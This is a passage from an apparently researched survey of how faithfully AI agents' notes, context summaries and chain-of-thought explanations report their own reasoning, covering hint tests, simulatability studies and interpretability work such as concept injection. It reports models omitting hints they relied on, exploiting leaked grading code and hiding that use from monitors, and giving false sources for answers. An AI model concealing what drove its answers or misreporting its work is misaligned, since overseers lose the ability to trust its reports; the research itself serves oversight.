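AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, tests more directly whether lessons generalise. Each scenario has three variants that differ in their details. Where a file drew on Opus's solution to a particular variant, the weaker models gained 5.9 to 22.2 points on that variant. On other variants of the same scenarios, they mostly gained little or nothing (−1.4 to +2.1 points), although one model at low effort gained 9.0. The variants are so similar that a good general lesson should have carried over. However, pass rates were already high, leaving little room for improvement, and the researchers describe this breakdown as exploratory.

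One AppWorld scenario shows how a lesson can fail on the next case. One variant asked for items that were liked *and* downloaded, and another for items that were liked *or* downloaded. The system merged the two procedures and kept only one of the rules, and two of the nine combinations did worse on this scenario with the files than without them.

The clearest gains on new tasks come from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A small model, Qwen3-8B, learned from 204 of its own attempts and then played 134 games set in rooms that were new to it. Its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% when the prompt always showed an example of the same chore, and from 74.6% to 82.8% when the example matched the type of chore in the game. With the fixed example, success at heating an object rose from 4% to 65%. The model had learned a general but narrow lesson, how to heat things in any kitchen.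 The new games used the same six types of chore as the old ones, and the model did not improve at the type that involves two objects.

A smaller test on office tasks had a similar result. The researchers made files from some of the tasks, tested them on 152 others, and found clear gains of 3.9 to 5.3 points in only four of the combinations. They conclude that transfer to new tasks remains an open question, and note that their main tests were not designed to measure it.

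### Lessons kept as trained weights

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores lessons as adapters instead of text. Adapters are small sets of trained numbers that modify a model while its original weights stay fixed. When an agent fails a task, it learns only that it failed and roughly how, for instance by giving a wrong answer or running out of steps. It reflects on the attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour. The system trains an adapter on these examples, loads it and lets the agent try again. If that attempt also fails, the agent tries once more without the adapter. On later tasks, the system can reuse the adapter from the most similar earlier task.

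The researchers tested this on GAIA, a set of research questions with short answers that a program can check. With a library limited to three adapters, success rose from 36.4% to 52.7%. But the lower figure counts first attempts only, while the higher one includes the retries. Their main GAIA experiment, which did not have the limit of three adapters, shows how much difference this makes:

| Method | Questions solved (of 165) | Success rate |
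|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 64 | 38.8% |
| Any of three plain attempts | 82 | 49.7% |
| Adapter loop, up to three attempts | 92 | 55.8% |

Plain retrying therefore accounts for about 11 of the 17 points, and the lessons for about 6. The researchers argue that their loop is much more efficient than this suggests, because it averages only 2.10 attempts per question and matches the results of six plain attempts. But the loop stops as soon as the checker reports a success. Plain retrying with a limit of three attempts would also average only 2.1 to 2.2 per question if it stopped at the same point. In a separate test on 100 browser tasks, the loop solved 54 and three plain attempts solved 55.

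Other results give better evidence that the lessons last. Kansal and colleagues gave the agent three more rounds at each of 185 tasks it had failed, with up to two attempts per round. With stored adapters, the agent succeeded in all three rounds on 18.9% of the tasks, compared with 9.7% for plain retrying. Adapters from easy GAIA questions also helped on 86 harder ones that the agent had not trained on. Success rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, while a plain second attempt would have brought it to 43%. The adapters' advantage over a second attempt was about seven questions, so the transfer looks real but is not large.

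On the main GAIA test, the adapter loop recovered 28 of 101 failures (27.7%), and a text file of accumulated lessons recovered 18.1%. The advantage of adapters over the text file may be smaller than this, because seven of the loop's recoveries came from the final attempt, which used no adapter. Adapters alone recovered 21 failures (20.8%).

Lessons stored in an adapter are also harder to check than lessons in a text file. A reader can spot a mistake in a text file, such as an instruction to delete rows in the wrong order, but nobody can read an adapter. A person could still inspect the examples that the system used to train it, but not what the model learned from them. So although an adapter may be a good way to improve an agent, it may be a poor way to find out whether the agent can state a true lesson.

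### False notes that help and true notes that go unused

A false lesson can raise an agent's score. Suppose an agent writes, "The checker rejects one correct answer in three, so always verify your result twice." The claim about the checker is invented, but agents that read it will verify more and probably pass more tasks. This is quite plausible if skill files work mainly by making an agent's procedure more consistent, as Jiang and colleagues found.

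A true lesson can also have no effect because the agent never reads it. Jiang and colleagues increased the number of skill files available to an agent from 5 to 100. The share of the files it used that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, yet its success rate stayed about the same. Using the right file did not guarantee success, and the agent could succeed without it because a related file often gave enough help. So when a large library of notes raises an agent's score, the gain should not be credited to the lesson written for the task.

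Even when we know that the agent read a file, we don't know which claims in it helped. Ni and colleagues added proposed changes to a file one at a time, always choosing the one that improved the score most. The score soon stopped rising, partly because a change that fixed some problems caused failures on others that the agent had previously solved. The value of a lesson depended on what else was in the file, so a score for the whole file can't be divided into scores for its claims.

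To test whether a note's content matters, an experimenter could replace the note with an irrelevant one of the same length, or remove one claim at a time and rerun the tasks. *SkillsBench* has no such control, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from giving the agent more text. Kansal and colleagues came closest to one by loading the least similar adapter. It recovered only 9.6% of failures, fewer than a plain second attempt did, so the content of the lesson mattered. To find out whether a lesson is true as well as useful, the experimenter would also need cases on which rival rules give different answers, as with the grid puzzles. The "and" and "or" variants in AppWorld are an example.

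### Summaries that replace an agent's history

The third use of notes is to keep a single long task going. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. For the main model that Kansal and colleagues used, the limit is 262,144 tokens, while the full records of its 101 failed GAIA attempts came to about 2.7 million. An agent that works for many hours can reach such a limit within one task. The harness then usually does something like this:

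1. It notices that the history is close to the limit and pauses the work.
2. It asks a model to summarise the goal, the work so far, the findings and the remaining steps.
3. It removes the older messages and builds a new prompt from the original instructions, the summary and perhaps the last few steps.
4. The agent carries on from there. When the history fills up again, the next summary covers the previous summary along with the newer work.

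An error in a summary that an agent writes for its own later use does more damage than an error in a report to a user, who can ask questions or check the action record. If the agent wrongly records that a test passed, it will build on that result. If a user said halfway through the task that the payment page must not change, and the agent leaves this out of the summary, it has no trace of the instruction unless it can look up the old messages.

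Losses can also build up because each summary starts from the last one. If every rewrite preserved 95% of the details, about 36% would be left after 20 rewrites (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the notes agents accumulate over many tasks can lose details in this way when the whole text is rewritten. Its method makes small edits instead, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and uses separate model roles for doing the task, drawing lessons from it and updating the notes.

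How often a model's notes are revised may also matter. When Ni and colleagues revised a skill file after every failed attempt, the process took about an hour, and the larger model then solved 61.8% of the test problems. Merging all the proposed revisions together took about three minutes and gave 65.8%. For the smaller model the two methods were nearly equal, and on two further measures the repeated revisions came out slightly ahead, so frequent revision seems to have done only limited harm.

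A complete and accurate history can be less useful to an agent than a short, selective note. Jiang and colleagues also gave agents cleaned-up records of earlier attempts in place of a distilled skill file. On Terminal-Bench 2, records of five successes lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's pass rate from 59.4% to 44.5%, while a skill file made from the same five attempts raised it to 75.5%. The records included dead ends and irrelevant exploration, which could mislead the agent or use up its time. It is therefore risky to judge a summary's accuracy by how well the agent does afterwards.

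Another reason the agent's final success is a poor measure is that the harness often changes in several ways at once. OpenAI's higher score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, came from keeping the model's private reasoning as well as from summarising old moves, so it doesn't show how much the summaries contributed. A cleaner test would copy the agent just before the summary, let one copy continue with the full history and the other with the summary, and ask both about specific facts and instructions from earlier in the task.

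Software can catch some errors before they spread. In the Zep system, a model summarises each finished attempt and has to cite a logged event for every claim. Ordinary code then deletes any claim it can't match to an event, and the system goes back to the events before it writes a skill file. This helps protect against invented results but does much less about omissions, because if the summary leaves out an instruction, the code has no claim to check.

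## Tests that change the question and compare the answer with the stated reasons

A model's explanation of a single answer can also leave out the reason that decided it, even if every reason given is sound. To catch such omissions, researchers change one detail of a question and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the detail affected the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

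### How a hint test works

The most common version uses multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hints added, it changes 200 answers to the hinted option, and 90 of the explanations for those 200 answers mention the hint. The measured faithfulness is 90/200, or 45%.

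Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the 200 answers may have moved to the hinted option by chance. Suppose another 40 answers move to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. That is 20 per option, so about 20 of the 200 probably moved to the hinted option by chance. Without those 20, the rate is 90/180, or 50%.

These tests measure only whether a model mentions the hints that the experimenter planted, so a model with a perfect score may still leave out other things that affected its answers.

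### From the first tests to reasoning models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who put biasing features into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an opinion from an authority. These features influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. According to the essay *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, this result refutes the idea that the question produces the chain of thought and the chain of thought alone produces the answer.

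Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the reasoning instead of the question. They cut a chain of thought short, added a mistake or reworded it, and had the model continue from the altered text. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model probably did not need the missing part. The answer depended on the text far more in some tasks than in others. The rewording tested whether the original phrasing held information beyond its plain meaning. On most tasks, the more reworded steps a model received, the more often it reached its original answer, so the reasoning seems to have depended on the plain meaning of the text.

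In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of test and found that answers depended more on the written reasoning when the model split a question into smaller ones. But a model could rely on every step it writes and still leave out something else that influenced its answer, such as the professor.

Chen and colleagues (2025) produced the first large result on reasoning models. As Young reports, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is complete. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing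 so less than 2% of the time.

### What open models write before the answer and in it

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 exam and science questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. Not all reasoning models, therefore, score as low as those in Chen and colleagues' study.

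In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately, using a list of keywords for each kind of hint. The analysis covers 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested.

| Where the keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
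| Neither | 11.8% |

The chain of thought contained a keyword in about 88% of cases, but the answer contained one in only 33%. For gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the chains of thought contained a keyword, but none of the 819 answers did. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best acknowledgement rate of the 12 models, yet in 92.5% of its cases the keywords appeared only in the chain of thought. A model's chain of thought can therefore disclose information that is missing from the explanation most users see.

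The kind of hint also matters:

| Hint | What the model sees | Keywords in the chain of thought only |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | An earlier turn in which it seems to have chosen the option already | 72.2% |
| Unethical information | A message that it has gained unauthorised access to the answer | 62.7% |
| Grader | Leaked grading code that accepts only that option | 56.2% |
| Metadata | Data attached to the question that list the answer | 55.4% |
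| Visual pattern | A mark that singles out the option | 40.9% |
| Sycophancy | An expert's opinion | 38.7% |

Young suggests that this pattern is a by-product of training rather than deliberate deception. If training rewards only the final answer, a model may learn to leave out of that answer an influence that would look suspicious, but still mention it in the chain of thought because doing so helps the model reason. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

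Keyword matching is a crude measure. The list includes "source", "sequence" and "evaluation", which can all appear by accident in a chain of thought thousands of words long. A short answer has fewer chances of an accidental match, so the real gap between the two may be smaller. The analysis also counts every case in which the model chose the hinted wrong option, including those where it might have made the same mistake without the hint. In those cases there would be no influence to acknowledge.

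### How the measured rate depends on the judge

Young's two studies report very different rates of acknowledgement for hints that give an expert's opinion. A language model acting as judge found that the chains of thought acknowledged this kind of hint in 53.9% of cases, one of the lowest rates. A keyword search on nearly the same set of cases found that about 97.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it. The two figures can both be right, because a model may write "the professor says B" without saying that this is why it chose B. Counting mentions and checking for admitted reliance therefore measure different things, even if both results are called faithfulness.

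In another comparison, Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. Their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and individual rates by up to 30 points. For the expert's opinion, agreement between two of the classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even the well-known 39% faithfulness score for DeepSeek-R1 depends on the judge. *Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (2026), a replication by an automated research system at the safety organisation Redwood Research under human direction, could not reproduce the score with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. R1's chains of thought looked far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had reported. When the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same texts, the score came close to the original. There is no independent record of what R1 relied on, so nobody can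 say which judge is right. Rankings of models by the same judge are probably more trustworthy than any single percentage, and comparisons between studies are the least trustworthy.

### Right hints and wrong hints

Anthropic had reported that its newer models followed hints too rarely for these tests to work. The Redwood replication tested 10 Claude models and 20 others, and found that all of them still followed hints. When the hint was wrong, a user's suggestion rarely changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer, but leaked grading code often did, and a mark next to an option did on 24% of the questions.

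All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because a right hint can only change an answer that was wrong the first time, and the model may solve the question on its second try without using the hint. When the researchers removed every question that a model had answered correctly at least once in five attempts without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points, but every model still had a gap. Young describes a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

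This makes it harder to draw general lessons from a model's successes. If a model gets a problem right because it found the answer in its files, its explanation may present a tidy derivation and leave out the file. A reader who uses that derivation on the next problem won't have a file with the answer. Because the original answer was right, nobody has an obvious reason to check the explanation.

### The dispute over omitted hints

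Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoT Is Not Explainability* that stated reasons are no basis for trust, because chains of thought frequently diverge from how models decide. A quarter of the papers they surveyed treated the chain of thought as a way to interpret a model. The share was higher in two fields where a false explanation could do serious harm, at 38% for medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and 63% for autonomous systems (17 of 27).

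In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, disagrees about what the omissions imply. It treats the chain of thought as a place to work through a problem, not as a full account of what influenced the answer. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything down, so there is no particular reason for the hint to appear in the text. If a hint takes several steps to decode, the model needs to write out those steps, and they should be visible in the chain of thought.

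To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One is a note in a software log that gives the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002. The questions were hard maths problems that the model had failed to solve in all ten attempts without a clue. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. A model that answered correctly had therefore almost certainly used the clue.

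METR scored the chains of thought under two definitions. The strict one requires the text to acknowledge that the model is using a clue, while the relaxed one only requires the text to show every major step. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This doesn't meet the strict definition, because the model gives a false source for the numbers, but it meets the relaxed one because it shows the calculation.

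Under the strict definition, models were unreliable even on complex clues. Under the relaxed one, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without a chain of thought. METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem and the chain of thought, without the clue, and judge whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It caught an average of 99% of the runs that used a clue even when the clues were simple enough to need no written reasoning.

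These numbers are impressive for monitoring models for bad behaviour, but false alarms could be a problem where such behaviour is rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, 10,000 runs would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones. The set-up was also somewhat artificial, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time and METR wrote an unusual prompt to make models use them. That prompt may also have led models to mention the clues more often. METR tried to counter this with prompts meant to make models hide their use of clues, and the results held up against modest efforts.

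Much of the disagreement is about what the chain of thought is used for. A monitor can become suspicious when a very hard problem suddenly has an answer with no working, whether or not the model's account is honest. The story about the dream would therefore be adequate for a monitor, but it would mislead a user who asked where the answer came from. METR's reply is least reassuring about simple influences, and many of the influences users care about are simple, such as a customer's sex or the opinion of whoever asked the question. The evidence supports reading a chain of thought for signs of trouble, but not treating it as a complete list of reasons.

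### Predicting a model from its explanations

Besides using hints, researchers can test an explanation by having an observer read it and predict the model's answers to related questions, as in the doubling puzzle. Simulatability is how well the observer can predict those answers.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns this idea into a score for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model reads a short profile, for example of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer for a second profile that differs in at most two features. They do this first without the explanation and then with it. The score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

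NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the observers predict 70% of the answers correctly without explanations and 79% with them. The NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. If they had started at 90% and reached 93%, the NSG would also be 30%, since there was less room to improve. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

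Across 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Average NSG varied widely by subject: it was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit.

A model that gives different answers to the same question can't be perfectly predictable, so part of the shortfall in NSG was unavoidable. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and estimated that the highest possible NSG was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 34.9%. Inconsistency therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

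The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way. When models predicted people's incomes, however, changes in education or occupation were more likely than changes in sex or race to make an explanation misleading. This suggests that models often have difficulty describing how they weigh the most relevant facts.

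A model's explanation may help an observer without drawing on self-knowledge, since any sensible account of heart disease could help. The study's evidence of privileged access is that models' own explanations helped more than those of models from other families that had given the same answer. The table gives the figures.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
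|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The advantage is consistent across families but small. An outsider's explanation gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, much as outsiders in the job-applicant experiment could guess most of what participants reported about themselves. These explanations seem to help an observer mostly by giving a good account of why someone would give that answer, and they add a little information about this particular model.

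### Human readers

The observers in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. They chose 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and wrote seven variations of each. For example, a variation of "Do all birds fly?" would be "Do some birds fly?" Participants saw the original question and a "robot's" answer, and were told to predict the robot's answer to the variation rather than give their own. In a second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation.

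Explanations helped both people and language models make better predictions. Participants' written comments suggest that they used the explanations to form their predictions. This is encouraging because most explanations are meant for people. However, GPT-4 and the two other models that Hong and Roth studied are now old.

When the observers were language models, the less capable one benefited much more. Chains of thought raised the accuracy of a weaker observer by 30 points and that of a stronger one by 15. Explanations written after the answer did slightly better, at 32 and 16 points, so chains of thought had no advantage. The weaker observer's gain may be inflated. On one type of variation it scored only 40.5% without an explanation, although random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no answers right. It could probably decline to guess, in which case an explanation could raise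 its score just by making it willing to answer. Hong and Roth also didn't test another model's explanations for comparison, so their results show that explanations are useful but don't establish that they contain self-knowledge.

### Whether correct answers have more faithful explanations

It would be convenient if a correct answer were a sign of a faithful explanation. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models:

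| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

By this measure, explanations of correct answers are considerably more reliable, though nearly a quarter still fail. But the experts could see only the text, and the sign of unfaithfulness they recorded most often was a skipped step. A model that actually skipped a step might write a chain of thought with the same gap, which would be a faithful record of poor reasoning.

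Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured faithfulness without relying on a reader's impression. They mapped which earlier steps each step logically needs, then used the model's probabilities to estimate how much each step also depended on other parts of the text. A model counts as less faithful if it depends heavily on steps its argument doesn't use. On maths problems and questions that combine several facts, unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct, but it was consistently associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions.

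The two studies disagree about how correctness relates to faithfulness, most likely because they measure different things. A sloppy chain of thought looks unfaithful to an expert and also tends to end in a wrong answer. This would produce the pattern that Shen and colleagues found even if sloppiness had nothing to do with faithfulness. Until the measures agree better, a correct answer is weak evidence that its explanation is faithful.

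### From the reasoning to the summary

A faithful chain of thought is of little use to someone who sees only a summary that misstates it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how models get from reasoning to summary, although the models summarised documents rather than their own work. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim. One version stated something that models accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other stated the opposite. The models had to reason step by step about a document and then report in one sentence what it said, whether or not it was true. Another model then classified the reasoning. The table gives the results, in percent, for the documents that contradicted what the models accept.

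| Reasoning and summary | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reasoning, faithful summary | 17.6 | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| Reasoning announces a correction | 11.8 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning gives no sign of a change, but the summary makes one | 3.2 | 13.4 | 7.8 |
| Reasoning argues that the source is untrustworthy | 65.1 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning supports a faithful summary, but the summary departs from it | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
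| Other | 2.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The summaries almost never contradicted the reasoning outright. The highest overall rate in any condition was 0.4%, for DeepSeek-V3 without its usual general instruction to be helpful. When a model's reasoning arrived at an accurate report, the model nearly always wrote one. Most of Claude's failures began in the reasoning, where a reader could see them. GPT-4o's most common failure is harder to catch, because its reasoning discussed the document's structure or style and the claim then changed without warning.

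The near-zero rate is probably a little too low, because the judging model was told to classify the reasoning without considering whether the summary was faithful, and a contradiction can only be found by comparing the two. Human annotators checked the labels for the summaries but not those for the reasoning.

This result is compatible with Young's, where more than half of the answers left out a hint that the chain of thought had mentioned, because an answer can omit something without contradicting it. Together, the two studies suggest that what a model includes in its final text usually agrees with its reasoning, and that the greater risk is that the text leaves out something that influenced the answer. A user who checks a summary only for false statements would not notice such an omission.

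Information can also be lost when a provider's separate system summarises a model's reasoning. None of the studies discussed here directly compares a provider's reasoning summaries with the full chains of thought behind them. This gap affects the hint tests because, for the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, the Redwood replication could score only the summaries, on the assumption that these were mostly accurate. In those summaries, GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed, while GPT-5 did so fairly often. The newer chains of thought may mention hints less, or the summaries may drop more of the mentions. If a chain of thought mentions the hint 80% of the time and the summary keeps half of those mentions, the measured rate is 40%, the same as if the chain of thought mentioned it 40% of the time and the summary kept every mention.

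OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could settle this by running the same hint test on both texts. Outside researchers could run it on an open model such as gpt-oss with their own summariser, but the results would not show how the providers' systems behave.

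## Comparing what models say with measurements of their internal activity

A provider could find that its reasoning summaries match the full chains of thought, yet both could misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Researchers who can measure a model's internal activity can check its account against the computation itself, but so far only for small parts of that computation.

### What researchers can measure and change

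A language model processes text through a series of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer updates. The final list determines which token the model writes next.

A single number in these lists rarely means anything on its own. Concepts tend to correspond to patterns across many numbers, which researchers call directions. A simple subtraction gives an approximate direction for a word:

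direction for "bread" = activations after "Tell me about bread" − average activations after the same request about other words

Adding this pattern to the activations makes the model more likely to talk about bread. The steering vector that made a model risk-seeking in the earlier experiment worked the same way.

Researchers can also train a probe, a small program that reads a fact from the activations, such as which answer the model will give. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. To find out whether it is, researchers have to change that part of the activity and see whether the output changes.

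Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised this or first worked out that the state is Texas. The researchers built a replacement model, which imitates the original using 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features activated which others. The resulting map, called a circuit, had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, it answered "Sacramento", which showed that the Texas step affected the answer.

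Circuit maps are partial. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The replacement model used to build the maps also reproduces the original imperfectly, and it doesn't explain how the original selects which earlier words to draw on.

### How one model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately, without writing any working. They found two paths running in parallel:

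- One path estimates the rough size of the sum from approximate values of the two numbers.
- The other path finds the last digit. It uses a stored association, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Later features combine the two results. For example, if the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, then 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, but the circuit contained no carrying step.

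The model's explanation is a good general lesson, because carrying the one gives correct sums, but it does not accurately describe how the model added. Both methods give the same answers, so a list of answers could not have shown which one the model used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned its explanations from human writing, while training shaped its method of adding without anyone describing that method to it.

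This finding comes from one small 2024 model doing arithmetic without writing out the steps. A reasoning model that writes out the carrying step can use the written digits to finish the sum, so the same explanation might be largely true of it. But the finding fits other evidence that models don't add as people do at school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, or spiral, and seem to add by combining the helices of the two numbers. A point on a spiral has both a height and a position around the circle, so this method may be related to Claude's separate treatment of size and last digit.

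If a model can misdescribe how it added two-digit numbers, a fluent account of its unwritten reasoning on a harder problem deserves little trust by itself. The addition example doesn't show how often such accounts are wrong.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work and often fails. Concept injection avoids the problem, because the researchers put a known concept into the model's activity themselves and then ask about it:

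1. They choose a word, such as "bread", and compute its direction.
2. They tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its activity, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. In some trials, they add the direction to the activations while the model reads the question and replies. In the others, they add nothing.
4. Another model grades each reply. To succeed, the tested model must report an injection before it mentions the word, and then name the right concept.

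The order matters in the last step because a model with "bread" injected into its activity will tend to write about bread, and could then infer the injection by reading its own reply, as any observer could.

Lindsey introduced this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using 50 words and a range of Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. The commercial models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

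A model's ability to notice an injection depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injection. A user who asks an agent for an ordinary summary gives it even less indication of what to look for.

Successful replies also contained claims that the experiment could not check. In one, the model detected an injected pattern for text in capital letters and correctly linked it to shouting, but also described the pattern as "overly intense". Lindsey warns that such details may be invented, so one true statement in a self-summary is weak evidence that the rest is true.

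Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles an agent reviewing its own work. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model called it an accident. But if he also injected the direction for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for thinking of bread. So the model seems to consult its earlier activity when it judges whether it meant something. The reason it gives can still be false, since here it thought of bread only because of the injection.

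### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored noticing and naming separately. They tested two large open models with 821 concept words, injected at many layers and strengths.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
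|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms in trials without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The percentages leave out incoherent replies, which strong injections often caused. There were also few trials without an injection. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would have about a 4% chance of giving no false alarms in 30 such trials, so a result of zero doesn't mean that they never happen.

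A model could notice an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. It could also name the concept without any self-knowledge. Once it has said that it detects a thought, it has to write some word next, and the injected direction makes "bread" more likely. This effect can't so easily explain why the model first said "yes", because bread has nothing to do with having received an injection.

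The wrong guesses support this distinction. If the models had a dim view of the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "flour" for "bread". Instead they mostly fell back on common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald also ran three experiments that affected noticing and naming differently:

- They put the injected word into the conversation beforehand, as an unexplained reply by the model. At the layers where this helped Qwen most, correct naming rose by 17.7 percentage points and noticing by 11.4.
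- They stopped the injection just before Qwen replied. It noticed injections about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
- They measured when the guesses appeared in Qwen's replies. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words on average. Correct ones came later, after as many as 43 words at one layer, as if the continuing injection needed time to win out over "apple".

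The rates for noticing injections are probably too high. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say "yes" when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. Even at a layer where it did distinguish the two, it claimed to detect a feeling of having hands in 29% of trials at one injection strength. It said "yes" more often about its own injections than to any of these other questions, so the effect seems real, but some of the 53.9% may come from a tendency to say "yes" to this type of question.

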